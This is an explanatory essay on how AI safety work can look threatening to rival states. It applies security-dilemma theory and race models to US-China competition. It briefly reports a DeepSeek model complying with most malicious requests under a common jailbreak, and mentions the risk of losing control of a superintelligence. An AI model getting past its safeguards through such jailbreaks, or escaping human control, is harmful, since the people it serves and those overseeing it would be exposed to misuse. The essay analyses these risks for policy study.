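# The AI security dilemma: when safety work looks threatening to rivals

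## What a security dilemma is and how it applies to AI safety

In a security dilemma, the measures one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Both sides may want only to be left alone, yet they can end up poorer, more heavily armed and closer to war than either wished. The idea comes from international relations, where scholars use it to explain arms races, alliances and some wars. It now also appears in discussions of artificial intelligence. A rival government might see work meant to keep AI systems safe as preparation for gaining an advantage. The most important rivalry is between the United States and China, and the work in question ranges from laboratory research to proposals for slowing AI development.

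### Herz, Jervis and the two variables

John Herz (1950) named the problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He traced it to anarchy, which in this literature means the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce their agreements. Without such an authority, neighboring groups have to worry about attack. When they gather power to escape the power of others, the others feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, they all keep accumulating power. Herz wrote in the first years of the nuclear stand-off, which he considered an extreme case of a very old problem.

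In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) asked why the dilemma is worse at some times than at others. He noted that inside a country, a person can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. States rarely have such harmless ways to protect themselves. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy big enough to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. When Germany began to build a large fleet before the First World War, British ministers saw it as a threat to Britain. They tended to overlook that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British navy.

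Jervis put much of the variation down to two things. The first is the offence-defence balance, which is whether attacking or defending is easier and cheaper with the available technology (geography counts too, since oceans and mountains help the defender). One part of the balance is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If the answer is less than a dollar, a build-up tends to die down, because each side can restore its security with a smaller addition than the one that provoked it. Another part is whether striking first with existing forces gives an advantage. If it does, waiting becomes dangerous for everyone, and a crisis can turn into a war that nobody planned. Beliefs about the balance matter as much as the balance itself. European governments before 1914 thought that attack had a great advantage, but trenches and machine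 guns favoured the defender, and the loss of life was enormous.

Jervis's other variable is distinguishability, or how well outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. He thought the dilemma nearly disappears when they can. Peaceful states can then recognise one another, get warning when another state starts acquiring offensive weapons, and agree to ban them.

People have long disagreed about whether offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the wars, said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis largely agreed. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit aircraft that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected forts on the western border to let Germany act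 more freely in Central Europe, since France could no longer march in. Nuclear weapons reverse the usual labels. A missile shield over a country's cities becomes threatening, because a government that no longer fears retaliation is freer to attack. That reasoning lay behind the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up most missile defence.

Put together, the two variables yield four possible worlds.

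| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell offence from defence** | "Doubly dangerous": peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and attack is the best protection | A security dilemma remains, but states can often find ways to be safe together |
| **Outsiders can tell offence from defence** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can act differently from aggressors and get warning | "Doubly stable": peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors give themselves away |

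No period fits the doubly dangerous world exactly, but Jervis thought that Europe before the First World War came near it. Most of history looks more like the world in which offensive and defensive postures are hard to tell apart and defence is stronger. He argued that the doubly stable world could have existed in the first decade of the twentieth century if leaders had understood their own weapons.

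Some scholars doubt that conditions vary this much. Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, technologies that favour the defender will give rivals less relief than Jervis hoped.

### A worked example

Jervis explained the underlying problem with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others go hungry. Although they all prefer the stag to a rabbit, the hunt can still fail, because a hunter who doubts the others will stay does better to chase the rabbit.

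Suppose two states each choose between restraint and building. If both restrain themselves, each gets a payoff of 4. If both build, each gets 2. If only one builds, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. These payoffs are ranked in the same order as in the stag hunt.

Let *p* be one state's estimate of the probability that the other will hold back. Restraint is then worth 4*p* to it on average, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is the better choice only if 4*p* > *p* + 2, which means *p* > 2/3.

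Say the state starts with a fairly trusting estimate of 0.8. Restraint is worth 3.2, building 2.8, and it holds back. Then it watches its rival launch a large programme under the name of "safety". It reckons that 30% of restrained rivals would run such a programme and that 90% of racing ones would, since a racing state has its own uses for the researchers and the computers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new estimate:

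(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.24 / 0.42 ≈ 0.57

Restraint now has an expected payoff of about 2.3 and building about 2.6, so the state builds. Its rival, which may have been restrained all along, sees this and has good reason to make the same calculation. Both states end up with 2, when each could have had 4 if both had held back.

The figures are invented, but changing them shows which factors matter. The programme lowered the estimate so much because it was three times as likely to come from a racing state as from a restrained one. If half of all restrained rivals ran programmes like it, the estimate would fall only to about 0.69, and the state would still hold back. The state's vulnerability also matters. If the payoff for restraining alone rises from 0 to 1, so that being exploited does less harm, the threshold drops from 2/3 to 1/2, and an estimate of 0.57 is enough for the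 state to hold back. This agrees with Jervis's view that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else. He also saw a use for inspection, and for breaking one big bargain into a series of small ones so that a single betrayal does little harm.

The state that launched the programme can misread its rivals because it knows it meant well. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether any nation that was not planning aggression had cause to fear the new NATO treaty. Acheson agreed that none had, and cited the Bible's line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues them. Jervis used the exchange to show how the error compounds when a government assumes its good intentions are obvious and so treats a rival's objections as evidence of guilt. Calling a programme "safety" work makes this mistake more likely, because it is hard to imagine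 an honest objection to safety.

### When the rival really is aggressive

The discussion so far has assumed that both states want only to be safe, as in the spiral model of rivalry, where they arm against each other out of mutual fear. In the deterrence model, one side really has aggressive aims, and the other's restraint encourages it.

The spiral and deterrence models lead to opposite advice, as the political scientist Stephen Van Evera explains in an MIT course handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. In a spiral, threats frighten or anger the other side and its reaction draws more threats, so conciliation is safer. Against an aggressor, firmness is safer, because a concession leads to further demands and makes later warnings hard to believe. Van Evera's tests for choosing between the models include whether the other state is an aggressor, whether it sees itself as one,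 whether its claims are legitimate, and whether the thing conceded adds to its power to demand more. Advanced chips plausibly would add to that power, if they let a country build AI that strengthens its position in later negotiations.

Fear can produce a spiral without anyone making a mistake. In another handout, *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera separates tragedies from blunders. In a tragedy, a state knows that its measures threaten others but sees no other way to protect itself. In a blunder, a state falsely believes that threats make others compliant, or that the other side has no real interest at stake. He cites the American advance towards the Yalu river in 1950, when Washington failed to see that China considered it vital to keep American troops away from its border. Understanding the rival better can prevent a blunder, but it does much less to prevent a tragedy, because the state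 would have to find a different way to protect itself.

A true security dilemma requires that both sides want only safety. Suppose, in the example above, that one state wants what it could take by building alone, so it values that outcome at 5 instead of 3. It then does better by building than by holding back, however much it trusts the other side. Reassurance cannot change its choice, and a neighbour that trusts it and holds back gives it the outcome it likes best. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, distinguishes the two situations by the source of the conflict. Interaction between states creates the conflict in a security dilemma, but mostly reveals it when their aims really clash.

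The two cases look much alike from outside, because the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. Jervis observed that if governments could tell the motive from conduct, they would know when they were in a security dilemma and would try to cope with it. Mistaking either motive for the other is dangerous. British leaders of the 1930s, who believed that needless suspicion had helped cause the previous war, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

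Even with Soviet archives open, Jervis reached only a mixed verdict on whether the Cold War was a security dilemma. He found elements of one, especially in the arms competition after the mid-1960s, when both governments feared inferiority more than they hoped for gain. But he thought the root of the conflict was "at best" a clash of social systems. He also described a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but better diplomacy does not help because no available arrangement can make both safe.

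In *Fear Factor*, Charles Glaser (2024) examines the security dilemma between the United States and China today. He questions the habit of dividing states into greedy ones to deter and insecure ones to reassure. He argues that many states are both, probably including America's main rivals, so toughness frightens them while restraint tempts them. Glaser, an American scholar writing about American policy, considers the dilemma mild across the Pacific as a whole, because distance, water and nuclear weapons all favour defence, but severe over Taiwan. There it is mixed with a dispute over who should govern the island. Chinese officials regard unification as a matter of security, not expansion.

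Glaser's *Foreign Affairs* essay also gives a real case of the inference in the worked example. The Obama administration moved more forces to East Asia in response to China's growing military strength. Beijing thought the American forces already there were ample for their stated purpose, so it took the additional ones as a sign of hostility.

### Three kinds of defensive AI work

Safety research is work meant to keep AI systems controllable, reliable and hard to misuse. Capability research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more. Both definitions depend on the purpose of the work, which a foreign observer has trouble seeing. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, an online essay of January 2025, uses a narrower working definition of AI safety, the technical means of preventing large-scale harm from the deployment of AI. It adds that technical means alone cannot deal with some other harms,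 such as mass surveillance or the strengthening of authoritarian governments. A rival will notice that gap, because an AI system can be entirely safe in the technical sense, doing just what its owner intends, even if the owner intends to use it to gain an advantage over others.

People use the word "defensive" for at least three activities in AI, and a rival has different reasons to worry about each.

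Technical safety research includes methods for making a model follow instructions, methods for inspecting its inner workings, and dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something harmful, such as breaking into computer networks. The worry is that owners can put a system to use once they can control it, and that safety work may have a capability side effect, meaning a gain in what AI systems can do.

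Defensive uses of AI are those that protect something. The standard example is a model that searches a country's own software for flaws so that engineers can repair them before an attacker finds them. If a rival runs the same software, the list of flaws also shows ways into the rival's networks. Even if nobody misuses the list, the repairs can worry the rival, somewhat as missile defence does, because a state with well-protected networks has less to fear from retaliation in kind.

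Rules and slowdowns restrict what people may build or sell. They include safety laws, international agreements and pacing, which is the deliberate slowing of work on frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time) by one party or several together. Export controls legally limit the sale of chips, chipmaking equipment or model access abroad, and governments defend these as protective measures too. In all these cases, rivals worry about entrenchment, meaning that the restrictions could make an existing lead last.

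In a close parallel from naval history, the same type of rule reassured Japan and then alarmed it within eight years. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one in return for an American promise not to fortify its Pacific islands. Jervis counts the bargain as a success for a time because it made attack harder for both sides. By 1930 Japan objected to the ratio itself. It wanted 70% of American strength in heavy cruisers, the Americans insisted on 60%, and the Japanese spokesman argued that the lower ratio would leave the United States able to attack.

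### Ray's four worlds of AI

Alex Ray tried applying Jervis's scheme directly to AI in a short online post, *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis' Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. He treats capabilities (roughly, the ability to take strategically powerful actions with AI) as offence and safety (roughly, the assurance that AI systems in use pose no catastrophic threat) as defence. The offence-defence balance then depends on whether organisations gain more strategic advantage by investing disproportionately in capabilities or in safety. Distinguishability depends on whether outsiders can reliably tell which one an organisation is investing in, which they cannot do if both kinds of research use much the same methods and experiments.

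In Ray's account, the world is doubly dangerous if capabilities bring the advantage and nobody can distinguish safety work from capabilities work. He thinks we live in this world. If safety brings the advantage but remains hard to distinguish, there is a security dilemma, though the parties may reach a settlement without conflict. If capabilities bring the advantage and everyone can see who is pursuing them, there is no security dilemma, and that visibility can serve as a warning that prompts negotiation. If safety brings the advantage and is easy to distinguish, the world is doubly stable.

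Ray says he holds the comparison lightly and has not studied the theory in depth. The analogy feels weak to him, and he calls the result neat but "not really a valuable strategic insight". His most specific doubt is whether safety could bring an advantage at all, because the benefits he can think of, such as easier recruiting, public support and partnerships, would go equally to an organisation that only seemed to care about safety.

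The analogy also fits poorly because defence in Jervis's theory protects a state from its rival, while safety in Ray's sense protects people from the AI system itself. Averting a catastrophe in California may also avert one in Shanghai, so a rival has some reason to welcome the other side's safety work, which it would rarely have with forts or warships. Capabilities are an awkward match for offence, too, because defensive work such as finding and repairing software flaws takes a capable model. The question about distinguishability survives these objections, and Ray says it was his whole interest in the exercise.

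Opinion on what follows from this falls into four camps. Some people argue that safety work can speed up the race. Others hold that keeping a lead is a safety measure, because a leader with a margin has time to be careful. Critics of the leading countries and companies see safety rules as a way to hold rivals back. Some researchers and officials believe that rivals can share certain kinds of safety work at little risk to either. The camps disagree about whether safety research can be separated from capability research, whether a rival can tell defensive AI work from offensive work, and whether rules proposed by the leader preserve its lead. They also disagree about whether talks, verification (technical or on-site checks that a party does what it says) or costly signals (sacrifices that a state with other aims would not make) can persuade a rival that it has nothing to fear.

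## The view that safety work can speed up the race

People who hold this view mostly accept that safety researchers mean well, but they worry about how others will respond. A developer that was holding back for fear of an accident may go ahead once an accident looks less likely. A rival government may see a large safety project as an attempt to get ahead. Either reaction can cancel the benefit of the safety work and, under some conditions, leave the world in more danger than before. The case rests on mathematical models of races and on strategic arguments about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Neither is direct evidence of how governments behave, so the case depends heavily on its assumptions.

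### A race in which caution costs speed

The usual starting point is the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, with every value between 0 and a number µ equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so any increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only that team's safety level affects the outcome. The project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

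A successful project is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1. µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so when µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

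Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

- **Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own.** Each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero.
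- **Each team knows only its own capability, *x*.** It chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams gamble and strong ones can afford to be careful.
- **Everyone knows everyone's capability.** The leader's safety level depends on its margin over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then its expected payoff. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, and this is as careful as the leader can afford to be.

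In the last two cases, the overall probability of disaster is the average of 1 − *s* for the winning team, taken over all the capabilities that chance might hand out. With µ set at 1.5, the formulas give these results:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 33% | 30% |
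| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 70% | 75% | 75% |

More enmity makes things worse, and in these examples so do more teams. Surprisingly, ignorance is safest in every row. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. This matters for safety work because much of it is measurement. A published dangerous-capability evaluation warns the public about a model, but it also shows competitors how far its developer has got.

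That conclusion depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replaced the rule with a weighted lottery between two states. The state with the higher score is more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on a parameter they call decisiveness, *m*. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 5 and an 88% chance when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

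Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners then does more to improve a side's chance of winning. Ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge, but public knowledge is now more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two when *m* rises above about 6. Below that point, the drop in risk when one side learns it is far behind outweighs the increase when the two sides learn they are close.

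Emery-Xu and colleagues give Cold War examples of how accurate information about a rival can slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had 4 such missiles and it had 40. Accurate information might have prevented that race. In the satellite race, accurate information had the opposite effect. President Eisenhower had given the American programme a low priority until the launch of Sputnik showed how close the contest was. By this reasoning, publishing evaluation results is most likely to do harm late in a race, when small leads count, and may well do good earlier.

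Neither model shows that safety research itself makes a race worse. In the original model, if each precaution slowed teams down less, the effect would be the same as a larger µ, which always lowers the risk. Halving that slowdown would reduce the chance of disaster from 75% to 52% for two bitter rivals who know each other's capabilities. Safety research can backfire only if someone had been holding back from a dangerous technology, and teams in this model don't have that option.

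### How safer steps can add up to more danger

Suppose that each new step in AI capability carries a 10% risk of a serious accident, and that rivals take only one step because they are afraid to go further. Researchers then halve the risk to 5%. The rivals are reassured and take three steps. Their chance of getting through all three without an accident is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. The total risk has risen from 10% to about 14%, even though each step is safer.

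Economists call this risk compensation. If the rivals had taken two steps instead of three, the total risk would have been 9.75%, and they would have cancelled nearly all of the safety gain. If they take three, the researchers have to cut the risk per step to about 3.5% to keep the total risk from rising above its original level.

The example assumes that the research caused the two extra steps. If the rivals were going to take three steps anyway, the same research cut the total risk from 27% to 14%. If they might take either one step or three in response, the research does harm on average only when the chance of three is above about 54%. The example also assumes that accidents are independent. If any accident would come from the same hidden flaw, and getting through the first step proves that the flaw is absent, the later steps add no risk and the total stays at 5%.

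In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper marked as preliminary, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) derive rivals' strong response from a model of a race between two states. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology, and in each period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. It can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version carries a higher accident risk than the weaker one, but a state at the top level can use the technology without accidents. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, while losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, the enmity between the states. Because *e* is always less than 1, each state would rather lose than cause a disaster.

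Stafford and colleagues prove that safety research can backfire between two states tied at the middle level when two conditions hold:

- The weaker version carries a low enough accident risk.
- The chance that an attempt with the weaker version fails harmlessly, bringing neither victory nor disaster, lies within a middle range.

Both states then use the weaker version as long as the accident risk of the powerful one is above a threshold, and small safety improvements that leave it above the threshold change nothing. Once research pushes the risk below the threshold, both states switch to the powerful version and the total probability of disaster jumps. Further research brings it down again, so the harm comes from modest improvements that carry the risk just below the threshold. These conditions are sufficient for the result but may not be necessary. Where there are several equilibria, the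 proof uses the least dangerous one, so the result does not depend on the states coordinating badly.

In one numerical example, one state is ahead and enmity is fairly low, at 0.3. If the powerful version has an accident risk above about 20%, neither state ever uses it before reaching the top level. Between about 17% and 20%, both use it if the state that is behind catches up. Below about 17%, they use the most powerful version they have at every stage. Safety research that lowers the risk from 21% to 19% therefore makes a disaster more likely.

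Greater enmity between rivals never makes the race safer, but it does make safety research more likely to help, because bitter rivals would use the powerful version whatever the danger. Safety research backfires mainly between rivals who dislike each other just enough to compete and are still cautious enough to wait. Anyone who thinks the United States and China are already racing as hard as they can has little reason to fear that it will backfire.

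The same paper also examines whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. The answer depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that an attempt with the less advanced technology will settle the contest, through victory or disaster. When this product is moderate, the state that is behind waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. When the product is high, that state gambles on technology it barely understands, and the danger falls if it catches up. This holds when the less advanced technology is very safe, the more advanced technology is moderately risky, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. So a safety programme that also widens the leader's technical margin could provoke a desperate rival or leave it so far behind that it gives up.

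Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes hold back a partial result until the work has advanced far enough to cut the risk substantially, or concentrate on making a less powerful version safe so that states will choose it. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries have refrained from fielding for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement might persuade those militaries that the weapons are safe enough while a lot of the danger remains. Stafford and colleagues do not conclude, however, that people should stop doing safety research.

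Some of the same researchers have also produced a model that makes the extreme result look less likely. Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe describe a curve showing the best performance a developer can get at each level of safety. A breakthrough shifts the curve, and competitors use some of the gain to improve performance. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive version built by the research group Modeling Cooperation with Trager, explains that competition can use up the whole benefit. Total risk rises only if the breakthrough helps at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation calls this outcome "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

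Compensation also stops when developers reach the limit of what they can build at a reasonable cost. A company already at that limit cannot respond to a safety improvement by going faster, so none of the safety benefit is lost. Safety research should then do the most good among the least careful developers. Treating the limit as fixed is a little generous, because the model leaves out capability side effects, which could raise it.

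The more defensible claim is therefore that safety research will reduce risk by less than its direct effect suggests. Total risk rises only if rivals are now holding back out of fear, the improvement is big enough to reassure them but too small to offset what they do next, and nothing else limits how far they go. In the example above, a rule that allowed only one step would have left the total risk at 5%. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose another way to tie research to restraint, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the state that is behind agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. Under some conditions, both states have reason to keep such a pact even if no one enforces it.

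### Racing for the sake of safety

A government may also decide that the best way to make superintelligence safe is to build it first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this strategy is self-defeating. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage, enough to undermine even a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. The second is that governments understand this, behave rationally, and care above all about their own survival.

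If both assumptions hold, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leading state to avoid a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The leader might keep the project secret, which Katzke and Futerman think unlikely given the data centres, energy and staff involved. Or the rivals might believe they can win, in which case the race is so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety. Good security stops rivals from keeping up by stealing the leader's work, but it also gives them more reason to use force.

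A state that got past this danger would still have to control the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how hard that is in general, but argue that a decisive advantage makes it harder. Gradual progress would let others keep pace or intervene, so the advantage probably requires a very rapid jump in capability, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, and could destroy the democracy the race was meant to defend.

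They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state therefore needs only about 11% confidence that its rival will hold back, compared with 67% in the earlier stag-hunt example, so even far from perfect inspections could provide enough assurance.

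The low threshold comes from the payoffs in the table, including the 0 for a state that holds back while its rival builds. That figure is hard to reconcile with the argument, because if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, that state may lose its independence. If its payoff is −100 and the others stay the same, restraint requires about 93% confidence. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a mutual race might also end in war or loss of control, so its payoff should be lower too. If that payoff is −90, the required confidence falls to about 56%. The threshold depends on how much worse it is to be left behind than to race, compared with how much better joint restraint is than winning alone. Rational governments could disagree about both differences.

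The paper's own example shows the difficulty. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not. If they think Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, they will build. Restraint becomes attractive only if they can lower the 20%, which requires verification.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they think a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and stay separate from the rest of the economy. This is probably the weakest part of their case. Companies that aim at superintelligence also sell frontier models to the public, so one large training run can serve both purposes. Katzke and Futerman concede that smaller or more widely scattered training runs would make verification harder.

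The argument is stronger as a warning about how a lead held by safety-minded developers looks to rivals. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calling for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Amodei presents this as a way to protect free societies, but a Chinese or Russian planner could reasonably take it as a statement of what the coalition would do with its lead.

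### Sabotage and the mistaken bid

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to act on that kind of fear. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they argue that if one great power makes a bid for sole dominance through AI, others will sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks on its data centres and then with missile strikes if those fail. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to keep nuclear powers from attacking each other. They present it as both a description of the current situation and a policy, since the threat of sabotage could stop everyone from rushing. They think agreements to halt AI development would be ineffective without verification.

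Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, breaks the argument into premises in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He assumes the United States is the leader and China the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | About 70% | Even superintelligence may struggle to disable every nuclear weapon |
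| Given that, China sabotages American AI enough to delay it by six months or more | About 60% | China may fear retaliation, or hope to catch up by copying |
| Given both, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% | Its leaders may think China is bluffing, or move development to hardened sites |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that the stand-off works as described. The same figures imply about a 17% chance of the most dangerous outcome, in which China does serious damage and the United States does not back down. The estimates are one analyst's judgements, and the premises affect one another. Delaney notes, for example, that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response.

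Other critics concentrate on what rivals can see. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts that the proposal frames the strategic situation correctly, but objects that nobody has drawn a clear line that a project must not cross, that rivals could not monitor such a line, and that the threats may not be credible. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, an article in AI Frontiers, makes a similar complaint. Delaney thinks vagueness is less damaging than these critics suggest. NATO has no exact rule for when it would shoot down a Russian drone, and Russia is still cautious. A state can also show where its limits are by starting with small attacks, which leaves time to negotiate before a larger one.

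This kind of uncertainty is particularly dangerous for an honest safety project, because a bid for dominance would have the same features. The project might gather a country's best researchers around a very large computing cluster, test the most capable models in existence, and keep the results secret so that criminals cannot use them. It might also use AI systems to work on safety problems, and Delaney names automated AI research as the most likely red line because it could lead to runaway progress.

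A rival may attack even if it thinks a bid is unlikely. Suppose it rates the harm of being disempowered at 100 and the harm of a strike at 20, including the risk of war, and is sure the strike would work. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance of a bid is above 20%. Say the rival starts at 10% and then sees the project move into hardened, closely guarded buildings, which 80% of bids and 30% of honest safety projects would do. Its estimate rises to about 23%, so it attacks even though it still thinks the project is probably honest.

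The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the strike had only an even chance of working, the rival would strike only if it put the chance of a bid above 40%, so in this example it would leave the project alone. Delaney's doubts that sabotage would succeed therefore count against this danger as well as against MAIM as a policy. The danger also depends on the rival believing that a superintelligence would be decisive. A government that expects to catch up within a year has much less to gain from a strike.

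In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that superintelligence gives states a motive for conflict whether or not anyone adopts their proposal. If that is right, a safety project risks being misread either way, and its designers have to consider how it looks to other states.

The dilemma is hardest to resolve in security. Protecting a model from theft is good practice, since a stolen model could end up with criminals or a hostile army. But a rival that can no longer see into a project, or disrupt it quietly with a cyberattack, has only cruder ways to stop it. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favour the MAIM stand-off should want data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and should not want the highest level of cybersecurity. Those who would prefer the United States to race should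 instead want hardened sites, training spread over many locations, and a credible promise not to use the lead to crush China.

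## The view that keeping a lead is itself a safety measure

Katzke and Futerman think that rushing to build superintelligence first invites an attack. Many people in Washington and in the AI industry worry more about a close race. They think AI will be safer if the United States and its allies stay well ahead of China, because a developer with a comfortable lead has time to be careful and because the Chinese government would misuse a lead. Anthropic has argued this at length, and has a commercial interest in doing so, because the policies it recommends would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

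### What a lead is supposed to buy

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be powerful enough to transform the economy and the balance of power. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models and the gap is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic expects such a close race to push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly. Governments might delay safety rules for fear of falling behind. With the larger lead, China would not match a breakthrough American model from 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies could use that time to set the rules.

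The race model of Armstrong and his co-authors supports this part of the argument. In a race with no secrets, the care the leader can take equals its margin divided by enmity (Δ/*e*), so doubling the margin doubles that care, up to complete safety.

A lead is also supposed to give bargaining power. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and thinks they are most likely to be productive while the United States has a large advantage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in talks with China, said at the Beijing summit in May 2026 that the two countries could have a "wholesome" dialogue because the United States was "in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent also attributed Beijing's interest in guardrails to the American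 lead.

By November the talks had produced an agreement to set up a direct channel for the two governments to warn each other of serious incidents, and Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This fits the claim that a lead brings a rival into negotiations, but it doesn't show that the lead has to be large. In April, Bessent had put the American lead at just three to six months, the Miami Herald reported. Chinese officials may also have wanted the channel for the same reason as the Americans, that an accident in either country could hurt both.

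Supporters of this view also argue that an authoritarian lead would be dangerous in itself. Anthropic points out that repressive governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and that AI could remove this limit. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. The military stakes could be just as high. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei imagined a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with, for example, 10 million assigned to military strategy and another 10 million to making drones. He thought a country three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

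Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. By its count, three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a DeepSeek model with a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence that one Chinese model of 2025 was much easier to misuse, but weaker evidence about which country's developers would better control a far more capable system.

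### How well China's aims are known

All of this could be true even if China wanted only to be safe. In that case the spiral model would apply, and an American drive for a large lead might frighten China into the race that Anthropic wants to avoid. People who want a lead therefore usually also claim that China's aims are aggressive and well enough known for the deterrence model to apply.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, made this claim most firmly in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). He said that the Chinese Communist Party does not seek coexistence and wants "run-the-table dominance" of the most important technologies and supply chains. He recommended that the United States and its allies keep "as large of a lead as possible".

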